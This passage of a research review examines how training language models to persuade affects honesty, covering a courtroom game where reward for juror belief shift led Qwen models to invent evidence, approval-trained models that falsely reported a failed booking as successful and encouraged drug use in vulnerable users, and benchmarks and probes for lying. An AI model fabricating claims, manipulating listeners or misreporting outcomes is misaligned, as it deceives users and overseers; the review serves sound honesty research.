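Both models became much more persuasive. Before training, Qwen3-4B moved the stubborn juror by 49 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B moved it by 37. After training, both moved it by 86 points, so a juror that began at 10 percent ended at 96 percent. Over the same 100 training steps, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. By the end, almost every conversation with the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73 percent of conversations when training used the neutral juror.

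In arguing the Ackerman case to the juror, the trained Qwen3-4B cited a handwritten note found in the room and surveillance video from the pub. Neither is on the list, and video did not exist at the time of the trial, which took place before the First World War. The model also wrote that "the evidence now strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%".

The stubborn juror's instructions probably explain part of the difference between the two jurors. The stubborn juror asks for specific, decisive proof, and when the record contains none, an invented confession supplies it. This juror has no reason to doubt the confession because it was told the evidence is reliable, whereas a human juror would ask to see the video.

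These are close to ideal conditions for lying, since the listener can't check anything, has grounds to trust the speaker and never meets the speaker again. The game is a good test of whether models learn to lie under such conditions, but its results are a poor guide to how many fabrications people would believe if they could ask questions.

Wei and colleagues then tested the trained models in two dialogues that were not used in training. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and knows facts such as whether it is quiet and whether it has a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy, and knows, for example, that exercise helps and herbal tea doesn't. Both models fabricated substantially more in these dialogues after the courtroom training than before it, and Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled.

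The models carried the habit into new subjects and roles. This is a wider spread than Chen and Gesche found among their advisers, who faced the same gambles each time. But all the roles involve persuading a simulated listener, so the result is much narrower than emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to many kinds of bad behaviour.

A larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed a similar pattern in the courtroom. It is still far smaller than the leading commercial models, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether those models would change the same way.

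### Honest strategies work too

To see what else changed, Wei and colleagues had a model read each conversation and look for 42 persuasion strategies. They class 31 as acceptable, such as citing evidence, telling a story or appealing to logic, and the other 11 as misaligned. The misaligned strategies are either distortive or coercive. Distortive strategies include fabrication and misrepresentation, which distorts real evidence. For example, a prosecutor misrepresents evidence by saying that a witness identified the defendant inside a shop when the witness saw a man of similar build near it. Coercive strategies include threats, false claims of authority and dictating what the juror should believe.

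After training, the average conversation contained over 25 percent more kinds of misaligned strategy. This number is harder to interpret than the count of fabrications, because some of the classifications are debatable. Telling the juror which decision to reach counts as coercive, although human prosecutors do it in their closing speeches. The strategies that count as acceptable include putting the listener under time pressure and exploiting confirmation bias.

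Wei and colleagues also measured which strategies were associated with success in 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror. Because a prosecutor with strong evidence tends to win whatever strategy it uses, they first subtracted the average result for each trial and for each combination of model and prompt. For example, if the juror ends at 0.8 on average in one trial and 0.95 in another, a conversation that includes an invented witness and ends at 0.9 counts in favour of fabrication in the first trial and against it in the second.

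Misrepresentation, fabrication and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most closely associated with belief shift. But several acceptable strategies were also associated with larger shifts, including logical appeals and anchoring, or using the first piece of information as a reference point for the rest. So the reward didn't require the models to lie. Wei and colleagues conclude that training could favour whichever effective strategies were easiest to find.

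One likely reason fabrication grew so much is that a logical appeal can use only the evidence on the list, while a model can invent unlimited evidence. The analysis can't confirm this because it measures only associations. In conversations with invented witnesses, the model's arguments may also have been more detailed or more confidently worded in other ways.

The exact counts are also somewhat uncertain. The same Qwen model served as both juror and auditor, so it could have the same blind spots in both roles. Human annotators agreed with 95 percent of the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations, but they could see those verdicts as they reviewed them. The 30 conversations also came only from models before training and models trained with penalties, not from the models trained only on belief shift, which fabricated the most.

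Rewarding a model during the conversation, rather than only for the final outcome, would make persuasion training more efficient but would not solve this problem. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) measures a simulated listener's belief during the conversation and rewards the model for its progress. This method produced much more persuasive models than training on the final outcome alone. Such a reward can score a message with a sound argument separately from a later message with an invented witness, but the invented witness will still score higher if it moves the listener more.

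### Rules, clean examples and penalties

To steer the prosecutor toward honest strategies, Wei and colleagues first added definitions of all 42 strategies to its instructions and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by only 6 percent for Qwen3-4B and 14 percent for Qwen3-8B.

They then fine-tuned each model on 614 demonstration conversations in which the auditor had found nothing misaligned. With the models' own conversations, misaligned strategies fell by 19 percent for Qwen3-4B and 27 percent for Qwen3-8B. With conversations written by GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, they fell by 45 percent for Qwen3-4B and 16 percent for Qwen3-8B.

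These improvements faded once reinforcement learning on belief shift began, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. Sometimes a model correctly identified the prohibited strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its speech anyway. This is unsurprising given how training works, because the rules and examples changed the model's starting point but the reward continued to favour the same messages.

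Changing the reward worked better. Training for 200 steps with the 0.3 penalty for each type of misaligned strategy reduced these strategies by 57 percent for Qwen3-4B and 55 percent for Qwen3-8B. The reductions were 72 and 61 percent for models that had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples. The penalized models went through the same kind of reinforcement learning as the others, so the increase in misaligned strategies must come from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

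The penalty also made the models' persuasiveness grow less in training. With it, belief shift grew by 27 percent for Qwen3-4B and 26 percent for Qwen3-8B, or by 31 and 49 percent with GPT-5.4-mini's examples. Without penalties, and with the basic instructions, it had grown by about 76 and 132 percent.

Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive strategies, and distortion was harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty applies once for each type of strategy, so a prosecutor that invents six facts in a conversation loses the same 0.3 as one that invents a single fact. Coercive language is probably also easier to give up. A prosecutor can stop telling the juror what to believe and still have a case, but it may lose the case if it drops an invented fact that was the only proof of guilt.

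### Rewards for being preferred

A model can also earn reward for being more appealing than a competitor, whether or not it changes what anyone believes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments on both versions.

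According to the abstract, a 7.5 percent boost in engagement on social media came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. That is a correct figure for Qwen, but it starts from a low base. The rates before and after training with audience comments were:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Relative change | Llama before | Llama after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
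| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | +12% | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16% | 0.98% | 1.37% | +40% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 items of each kind, so the number of Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49, while Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. A rough calculation that treats the messages as independent samples suggests that the rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media is the only increase in the table clearly larger than chance would produce. The number of Llama's sales pitches with misrepresentations, for instance, rose from about 23 to 27. Still, nine of the ten rates rose, which is harder to attribute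 to luck than any one of the smaller increases.

Two of the abstract's three headline comparisons also combine numbers from different training runs. The abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. In the paper's tables, the sales increase is for Llama trained only on winning messages, and that model's misrepresentations rose by 5.7 percent. The 14 percent rise is for Llama trained on audience comments as well. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

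Some of the falsehoods are minor. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the news story said at least 78. Both are still fabrications, and nothing in the reward discouraged them. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers could use outside knowledge to catch and punish them.

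Overall, their results suggest that training on audience preference tends to make models slightly less truthful, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the task. Truthfulness fell far more in the courtroom game, where the reward measured belief directly and the listener accepted whatever it was told.

### Rewards for being liked

Rewarding a model for users' approval can teach it the opposite of what rewarding it for changing their minds would. In an early experiment with approval rewards, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on a thumbs up or thumbs down from simulated users. When those users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme. This agreement would earn no reward for attitude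 change, because the users' views stayed the same.

When the truth was unwelcome, rewarding a model for user approval taught it to deceive users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

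The model also learned to treat users differently. Some simulated users who talked about their personal problems rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A developer who tested the model on typical users would have missed the problem. A model rewarded for changing attitudes could in principle learn, in a similar way, to fabricate claims only for listeners who seem unlikely to check them.

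Williams and colleagues also found something that looks a lot like human self-persuasion. They let the trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, although training hadn't used any written reasoning. The reasoning was heavily distorted toward justifying whatever training had rewarded, which they call "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). It resembles a debater's one-sided search for arguments, and it came from reward alone. But the justification is text that the model produces on the way to its reply, so it doesn't establish what the model would say is true if someone asked for an accurate answer.

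As in the courtroom game, earlier training in good behaviour gave little protection. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Penalties like those in the courtroom game carry a similar risk, because they apply only to what the auditor notices.

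### How well simulated listeners represent people

Wei and colleagues, El and Zou, and Williams and colleagues all trained their models on simulated listeners. Simulated listeners are cheaper than human participants and don't tire, but they respond to different things than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models' judgments about whether an argument would change someone's belief with records of which arguments had changed people's minds. Every model's judgments matched the human results only slightly. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

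A persuader trained on such a listener should therefore learn to supply signs of credibility, and inventing a document is an easy way to do so. Language models may also give up correct beliefs too readily. Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues make this point in the title of their August 2026 paper, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on human listeners. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political positions with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, using a model with web search whose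 ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making the models more persuasive. In the first, which they call reward modelling, they trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the predictor chose one. This method selects persuasive messages but doesn't change the persuader's weights, so the model gains no lasting tendency to write them.

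Selecting replies this way increased the persuasive effect of open Llama models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It increased the persuasive effect of commercial models by only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike and the predictor had less to choose from.

The second method changed the weights by fine-tuning Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. El and Zou also trained models to imitate winning messages, but here the researchers selected conversations by how much people's attitudes changed. The fine-tuning did not measurably improve persuasiveness. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, perhaps because more capable models had written many of the training conversations.

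So a model can learn from what persuades people without becoming less accurate. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning would also preserve accuracy, because the models were trained to imitate a fixed set of conversations. They did not generate new messages and get rewarded for the ones that worked.

### Whether the false claims do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues' most informative results about truthfulness come from changing the prompt, which involves no training, so the closest human comparison is with laboratory volunteers. The most persuasive of the eight prompts told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. That prompt shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

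Accuracy fell as the number of facts increased. When the prompt asked for facts, 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Models in these conditions made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

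The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Across all conditions, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. Their results fit the explanation that people respond to the amount of information, and that a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce a lot of it.

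If that is right, a reward from human listeners might increase false claims even though it is no higher for false claims than for true ones. Messages with more facts would also contain more errors, and training would reinforce both. Better fact-checking could then remove many of the errors without making the messages much less persuasive, unlike in the courtroom, where the misaligned strategies were among the most effective.

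The evidence for this isn't conclusive. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it barely tested the effect of extensive fabrication. The two projects also used different measures, since the fact-checker looked for untrue claims and the courtroom auditor looked for claims with no basis in the prosecutor's evidence. But the contrast is plausible, because participants already knew something about UK politics and were free to disbelieve the model, whereas the juror had only the prosecutor's word and an assurance that it was reliable.

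### Preference training on human attitude change

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, came closer to using human attitude change as a reward. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which ended the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments and finally applied preference optimization, using changes in readers' ratings to decide which argument in each pair was better.

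Then 835 people in the United States read texts on ten issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, or by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization raised it to 0.185, a further increase of 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Dalmiere and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the final stage, preference optimization, is useless. The margin of error implied by their figures runs from about 0.05 below the previous stage to 0.06 above it, so preference optimization could have made the model up to a third more persuasive. The preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the fine-tuning examples, so they may have taught the model little new. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes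 the weights, was also at least ten times lower than in the previous stage.

Dalmiere and colleagues found that texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. This casts some doubt on their measurements, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points. Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment also can't show whether preference training affects honesty, because they measured attitudes and not the accuracy of the texts.

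Neither experiment on human listeners trained a model with repeated rounds of reinforcement learning on attitude change and then counted its fabrications, so the evidence that such a reward greatly increases fabrication comes from simulated listeners. For human listeners, the evidence is that some ways of increasing persuasiveness reduce accuracy, by amounts ranging from small to large, and that training a model to imitate persuasive conversations can improve accuracy.

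### Deployed systems

None of these papers identifies a deployed system that its developer trains on attitude change. Williams and colleagues cite documented cases of developers retraining models on feedback from real users, which rewards the models for gaining users' approval. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. But an organisation can use a model for persuasion without training it on the results.

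A model may also become more persuasive when its developer trains it for other purposes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's additional training, whose methods they couldn't observe. OpenAI may have aimed for persuasiveness, or it may have rewarded something that goes with it, such as longer and more detailed answers.

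## Tests of whether a trained model believes its own fabrications

When the model trained as the prosecutor in the courtroom game tells the juror about a handwritten confession that isn't on the evidence list, it may be lying, or it may be mistaken about what the list contains. Comparing the claim with the model's answer outside the persuasive task (its elicited belief) helps to distinguish a lie from a mistake.

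### Comparing claims with elicited beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a standard test. It defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends someone to accept as true. Honesty depends on whether a model's claims match its beliefs, and accuracy depends on whether those beliefs match the facts, so a model that repeats a false belief is inaccurate but honest.

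The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 percent). The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement.
2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same fact three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, two more questions approach it indirectly.
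3. A second model records which answer, if any, each response commits to, and a program compares the answers.

If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark treats the model as having no belief on the matter, so its statement can't count as a lie. Evasive answers under pressure don't count as lies either. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its role after the pressure prompt and asked whether its statement had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6 percent of cases.

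Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples that contained a lie ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2.

An elicited belief is most informative when it contradicts what the model claimed. If a model consistently answers that the evidence list contains no confession, and then tells a juror about one in a speech, ignorance can't fully explain the claim. But this doesn't prove that the model represented the correct answer while writing the speech.

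We learn less from a wrong answer to the neutral question, because the model may have misread the list, tend to answer "true", or still be playing its role. The method also misses deception that involves no false statement, such as a prosecutor leaving out Mrs Ackerman's testimony.

A good test also needs cases where the convenient answer is correct. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes them in a test of customer-service agents. Before each conversation, the model reads a policy and a customer's record and answers a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. A later denial counts as a lie only if the model answered this question correctly. The company owes the customer something in 64 of the 112 cases and is right to refuse in the other 48, so a model that always answered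 "yes, the customer is entitled" would be wrong in those 48.

### Asking models about the prosecutor's claims

Wei and colleagues tested whether their courtroom models recognised fabrications as follows:

1. They saved copies of each model before reinforcement learning, after 50 steps and after 100 steps.
2. Each copy argued the test trials before the stubborn juror, and the auditor model extracted 100 fabricated claims from its speeches.
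3. Every copy then judged all three sets of claims, so the original model also judged the final model's inventions and the final model judged the original's.
4. Each copy answered both when asked directly, outside the conversation, and when the judge interrupted it in role.

The error rate is the share of fabricated claims that a copy accepted as true. Three patterns appeared in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, whichever copy judged them. Later copies made more errors than earlier copies on the same claims. Copies also made more errors in role than when asked directly.

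The final model produces claims that are easier to judge, which makes sense if training leads to bolder inventions. For example, a surveillance video in a Victorian theft case is easier to reject than a slightly wrong detail about a witness. Having easier claims to judge partly offsets the final model's poorer judgment.

Training could make a model worse at recognising fabrications and still greatly increase how often it deceives. Suppose the original model accepts 30 percent of its own fabrications as true, while the final model accepts 40 percent of those same claims but only 25 percent of its own. Since the final model also fabricates about six times per trial instead of once, the number of its own fabrications that it can recognise as false would rise from 0.7 to 4.5 per trial.

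Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication sometimes comes from a failure to recognise unsupported claims rather than from deliberate deception. This is a reasonable description of the errors, but it does not establish what caused them.

### Error, agreement or self-deception

The in-role result is the hardest to interpret because the model is still the prosecutor, with a case to win, when the judge asks for the truth. MASK has a category of pressure prompts that ask a model to confirm an earlier lie while in character, and it treats the reply as a statement under pressure, not as a belief. By that standard, some in-role errors could be further lies.

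The courtroom conversation also contains the prosecutor's earlier arguments, which could sway the model's answer in the way that preparing only one side sways a debater. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that seem to offer new evidence, because such prompts could change the model's belief instead of testing its honesty. The model may also find the evidence list harder to use because the text is longer.

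The direct question avoids these problems, so the decline between earlier and later copies is better evidence of a lasting change. But the decline differs from human self-persuasion in two ways. First, the claims come from trials that the models never saw in training, so training can't have taught the final model that a confession was found in Storey Street. It can only have changed how the model judges claims of that kind. Second, the final copy did worse even on claims written by the original copy, whereas a debater's beliefs shift toward the side she has argued.

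At least three changes could explain the decline. The model may have become less accurate in general, since the persuasion reward does nothing to preserve careful reading. It may have started agreeing more often, either with any claim or with claims that help the prosecution. Or it may have come to represent invented evidence as true, which would be the closest of the three to self-deception.

The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every claim in it was false. Suppose a model initially accepts 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, and later accepts 33 percent of the false ones. Psychologists measure how well a judge separates true from false with

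*d*′ = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted),

where *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with *z*(0.5) = 0. The model starts with a *d*′ of about 2.1. If it later accepts 81 percent of true claims, *d*′ falls to about 1.3, and it has become less accurate. If it accepts 95 percent, *d*′ stays at 2.1, and it has only become readier to say "true". The result for false claims is 33 percent in both cases.

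The missing control is therefore a set of true claims. To detect a preference for the prosecution, researchers would also need true and false claims that help the defence. The explanations predict different changes in the error rates:

| What training changed | False, helps prosecution | True, helps prosecution | False, helps defence | True, helps defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate overall | More errors | More errors | More errors | More errors |
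| Readier to answer "true" | More errors | Fewer errors | More errors | Fewer errors |
| Readier to agree with the prosecution | More errors | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | More errors |
| Represents invented prosecution evidence as true | More errors | No change | No change | No change |

Wei and colleagues asked whether each statement was "a TRUE, accurate fact about this case", which isn't quite the same as asking whether the evidence list supports it. Their example from the Hammersmith trial is the claim that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd. If the list mentions no such report, "true" is a defensible answer. Under the auditor's instructions, statements about missing evidence don't count as fabrications, so this claim shouldn't have been in the test. If many claims were like this one, some of the errors would reflect a looser idea of what counts as support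 rather than a false belief about the trial.

### Training models to recognise fabrications

If the models fabricated because they couldn't recognise unsupported claims, teaching them to do so should help. Wei and colleagues tried this by adding a second objective to the persuasion training:

total loss = persuasion loss + λ × detection loss.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. The detection loss for a claim that the model has to mark as true or false in role is −log(probability of the correct label), which shrinks as the model becomes more confident in that label. The researchers adjusted λ during training so that the detection objective pushed the weights a quarter as hard as the persuasion objective.

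The training claims came in four kinds, with 481 of each. The true claims were real items from the evidence lists and paraphrases of them, while the false ones were fabrications from the models' speeches and real items with one detail changed. The trained models recognised fabrications almost perfectly, but after 100 steps they used about as many kinds of misaligned strategy per trial as models trained on belief shift alone.

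Penalizing misaligned strategies substantially reduced their use but didn't significantly improve the models' ability to detect fabrications. So a model's honesty and its ability to judge claims can apparently each improve without the other. One would expect this if the reward doesn't depend on what the model believes.

Two details weaken this result. The first is a possible shortcut in the detection training. The models' fabrications averaged about 10 words, while the other three kinds of claim averaged between 32 and 35, so the short claims in the training set were mostly false. The test consisted of 200 more extracted fabrications, so a model could have scored well by rejecting short claims without comparing them with the evidence. Including short true claims would rule this out.

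The second is that the measure of behaviour counts kinds of strategy, not individual fabrications. A model that went from six fabrications per trial to two would still be counted as using the strategy "false information" once. The result shows that better detection didn't make the models broadly well behaved, but it doesn't rule out a useful reduction in the number of false claims.

Detection training made the models' answers more accurate but didn't improve their behaviour in court. In the debating study, a larger payment for accuracy was meant to reduce the bias in debaters' private answers, and the evidence that it did so is inconclusive. The two results concern different things, because Schwardmann and colleagues didn't test whether debaters with more accurate beliefs made fewer false claims in their speeches.

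The interventions also differed. Debaters learned that an accurate answer would earn them more, but nobody taught them how to find it, whereas the models were trained on nearly two thousand labelled examples. A closer human equivalent would be to train debaters with feedback until they could reliably spot unsupported claims, and then count such claims in their next speeches. For models, the closest equivalent to paying debaters for accuracy would be to tell the model in its prompt that its answer will be scored for accuracy, without changing its weights.

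### Indifference to truth

The models' written reasoning suggests that deception and mistaken belief may not be the only possibilities. In one trial, Samuel Harvey was accused of assaulting an attorney on 3 November 1849. The instructions prohibited false evidence, and Qwen3-4B wrote that it would make no false claims and that its evidence was "factual, tied to a dated, verifiable document". It then cited a threatening letter that wasn't on the list. It dated the letter 1 November, two days before the assault, but described this as a week before.

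In a forgery trial, the trained Qwen3-8B wrote down what evidence would remove the juror's remaining doubt, including a handwriting expert and bank records. It then presented this evidence under item numbers that didn't exist. The reasoning in both cases contains no acknowledgment of an invention and no check of the claim against the list. Written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences a model's output, but these passages look more like supplying whatever the argument needs than hiding a known fact.

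The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech of this kind bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a way to measure this in language models. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's belief that each statement is true, measured as a probability, and whether the model asserts it.

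Suppose an assistant sells four phones and gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 that they have a certain feature. If it says only the first two have the feature, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it says only the last two have it, *r* is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because consistent lies also depend closely on belief. If it says only the first and third have it, *r* is 0.14 and the index is 0.86.

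Liang and colleagues applied the index to models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, which in this case rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In simulated shopping conversations, the assistant's private information sometimes showed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, sometimes showed that it didn't, and sometimes left the matter open. These are the shares of conversations in which Llama-3-8B told the user that the product had the feature:

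| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The increase for unknown features is the closest to fabrication, since the assistant had no evidence for its claim. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

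The courtroom models, by contrast, did become worse at judging claims. The tasks may explain the difference. The shopping assistant only has to look up one feature in a short table, while the prosecutor has to compare an open-ended claim with a list of testimony. The shopping assistant was also rewarded for satisfying users rather than changing their minds.

The index can't separate indifference from calculated lying. Suppose the phone seller tells customers that every phone has the feature except the last, because nobody would believe this about the last one. The index would be 0.35, much higher than for an honest seller, although this seller kept careful track of the truth. The measure of "internal belief" is also less direct than its name suggests. It is the probability the model gives to an answer in a multiple-choice question, so it comes from the model's output like any other elicited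 belief.

Liang and colleagues also studied paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, the estimated harm from paltering to users' purchasing decisions nearly doubled, and paltering became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language they measured. Comparing the model's claims with its beliefs would not detect paltering, because each statement matches what the model would say if asked.

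### Looking for truth inside the network

Researchers can also look for a record of the truth in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. Its AUROC score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

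Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, applied a probe to models trained with a reward that led them to bluff. The models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. They earned reward for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, but for answering "underivable" only with supporting work that a checker accepted. Under some settings, the models came to answer "derivable" on at least 80 percent of the problems where that answer was false.

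The researchers fitted their probe before this training and did not change it afterward. In ten models that had learned to bluff, it still ranked the problems well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, but the scores for underivable problems had risen. With its original cutoff, the probe classified between 55 and 98 percent of those problems as derivable.

So the model still represented true and false statements differently, but the boundary between them no longer fitted. If persuasion training has the same effect, a prosecutor model might accept more fabrications when asked, yet still represent them differently from real evidence. That would resemble the readiness to answer "true" more than a loss of accuracy.

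Probes can also mislead. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One trained version of Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. A probe fitted only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, which could suggest the truth had disappeared or been reversed. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

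This is because the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same when it speaks to an ally. A probe fitted on those conversations may learn to detect either one. A probe for prosecutor models would face the same problem if every true claim in its training set also helped the prosecution. The training set, like the question-and-answer test, needs to include true claims that help the defence.

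A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Jayabahu stated the secret bit in the prompt, so the probe may have found only a stored copy of it. When Jayabahu pushed Gemma's activations along the direction the probe had found, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Likewise, a prosecutor model's activations could contain information about the evidence list that doesn't affect its speeches.

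*Social Priors* (2026) describes a useful test of whether what a model represents as true has really changed. The researchers fitted a probe on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 versions fine-tuned on text about different versions of the world. The probe still separated ordinary true and false statements, with scores between 0.94 and 1.00. They also checked whether negating a claim lowered the probe's score when the model represented the claim as true and raised it when the model rejected the claim. A merely agreeable model would probably accept both the claim and its negation. The scores moved in the expected direction in all 12 cases they could test.

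Even that check leaves some doubt about what a probe detects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. This makes courtroom fabrications hard to test, because a successful one fits the rest of the story. If a model invents a confession found under the bed, a probe might give the claim a high score just because it is plausible.

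No published study appears to have applied a truth probe to the activations of a model trained to persuade. The belief probes in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* are yes-or-no questions to the simulated listener, so they don't measure what the persuader represents as true.

The experiment would be fairly simple to run on the courtroom models. Researchers could fit a probe on the original model, using true and false claims that help each side, and apply it unchanged to the later copies. If the probe scored all claims higher in those copies, that would suggest a general shift toward "true". If it scored only invented prosecution evidence higher, and the negation of that evidence lower, that would be the best sign yet of something like self-deception.

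## Human psychology experiments repeated on language models

Volunteers with no training in persuasion can talk themselves into a position, so language models without that training might too. Some researchers have tested this by giving ordinary chatbots the same tasks that psychologists give people. The chatbots' weights stay fixed, and only the text of the conversation changes.

### GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin

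*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) applied a method from cognitive dissonance research to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the human studies, people write an essay for a position they may not hold and then report their own attitude. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a positive essay about Vladimir Putin, a negative one or, as a control, one about the normal distribution in statistics.

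The researchers then introduced what they said was an unrelated task, telling the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin. The model rated him on four seven-point scales, including his overall leadership and his impact on Russia. In a first experiment with 150 conversations, the average rating was about one standard deviation higher than the control group's after a positive essay and about one standard deviation lower after a negative essay.

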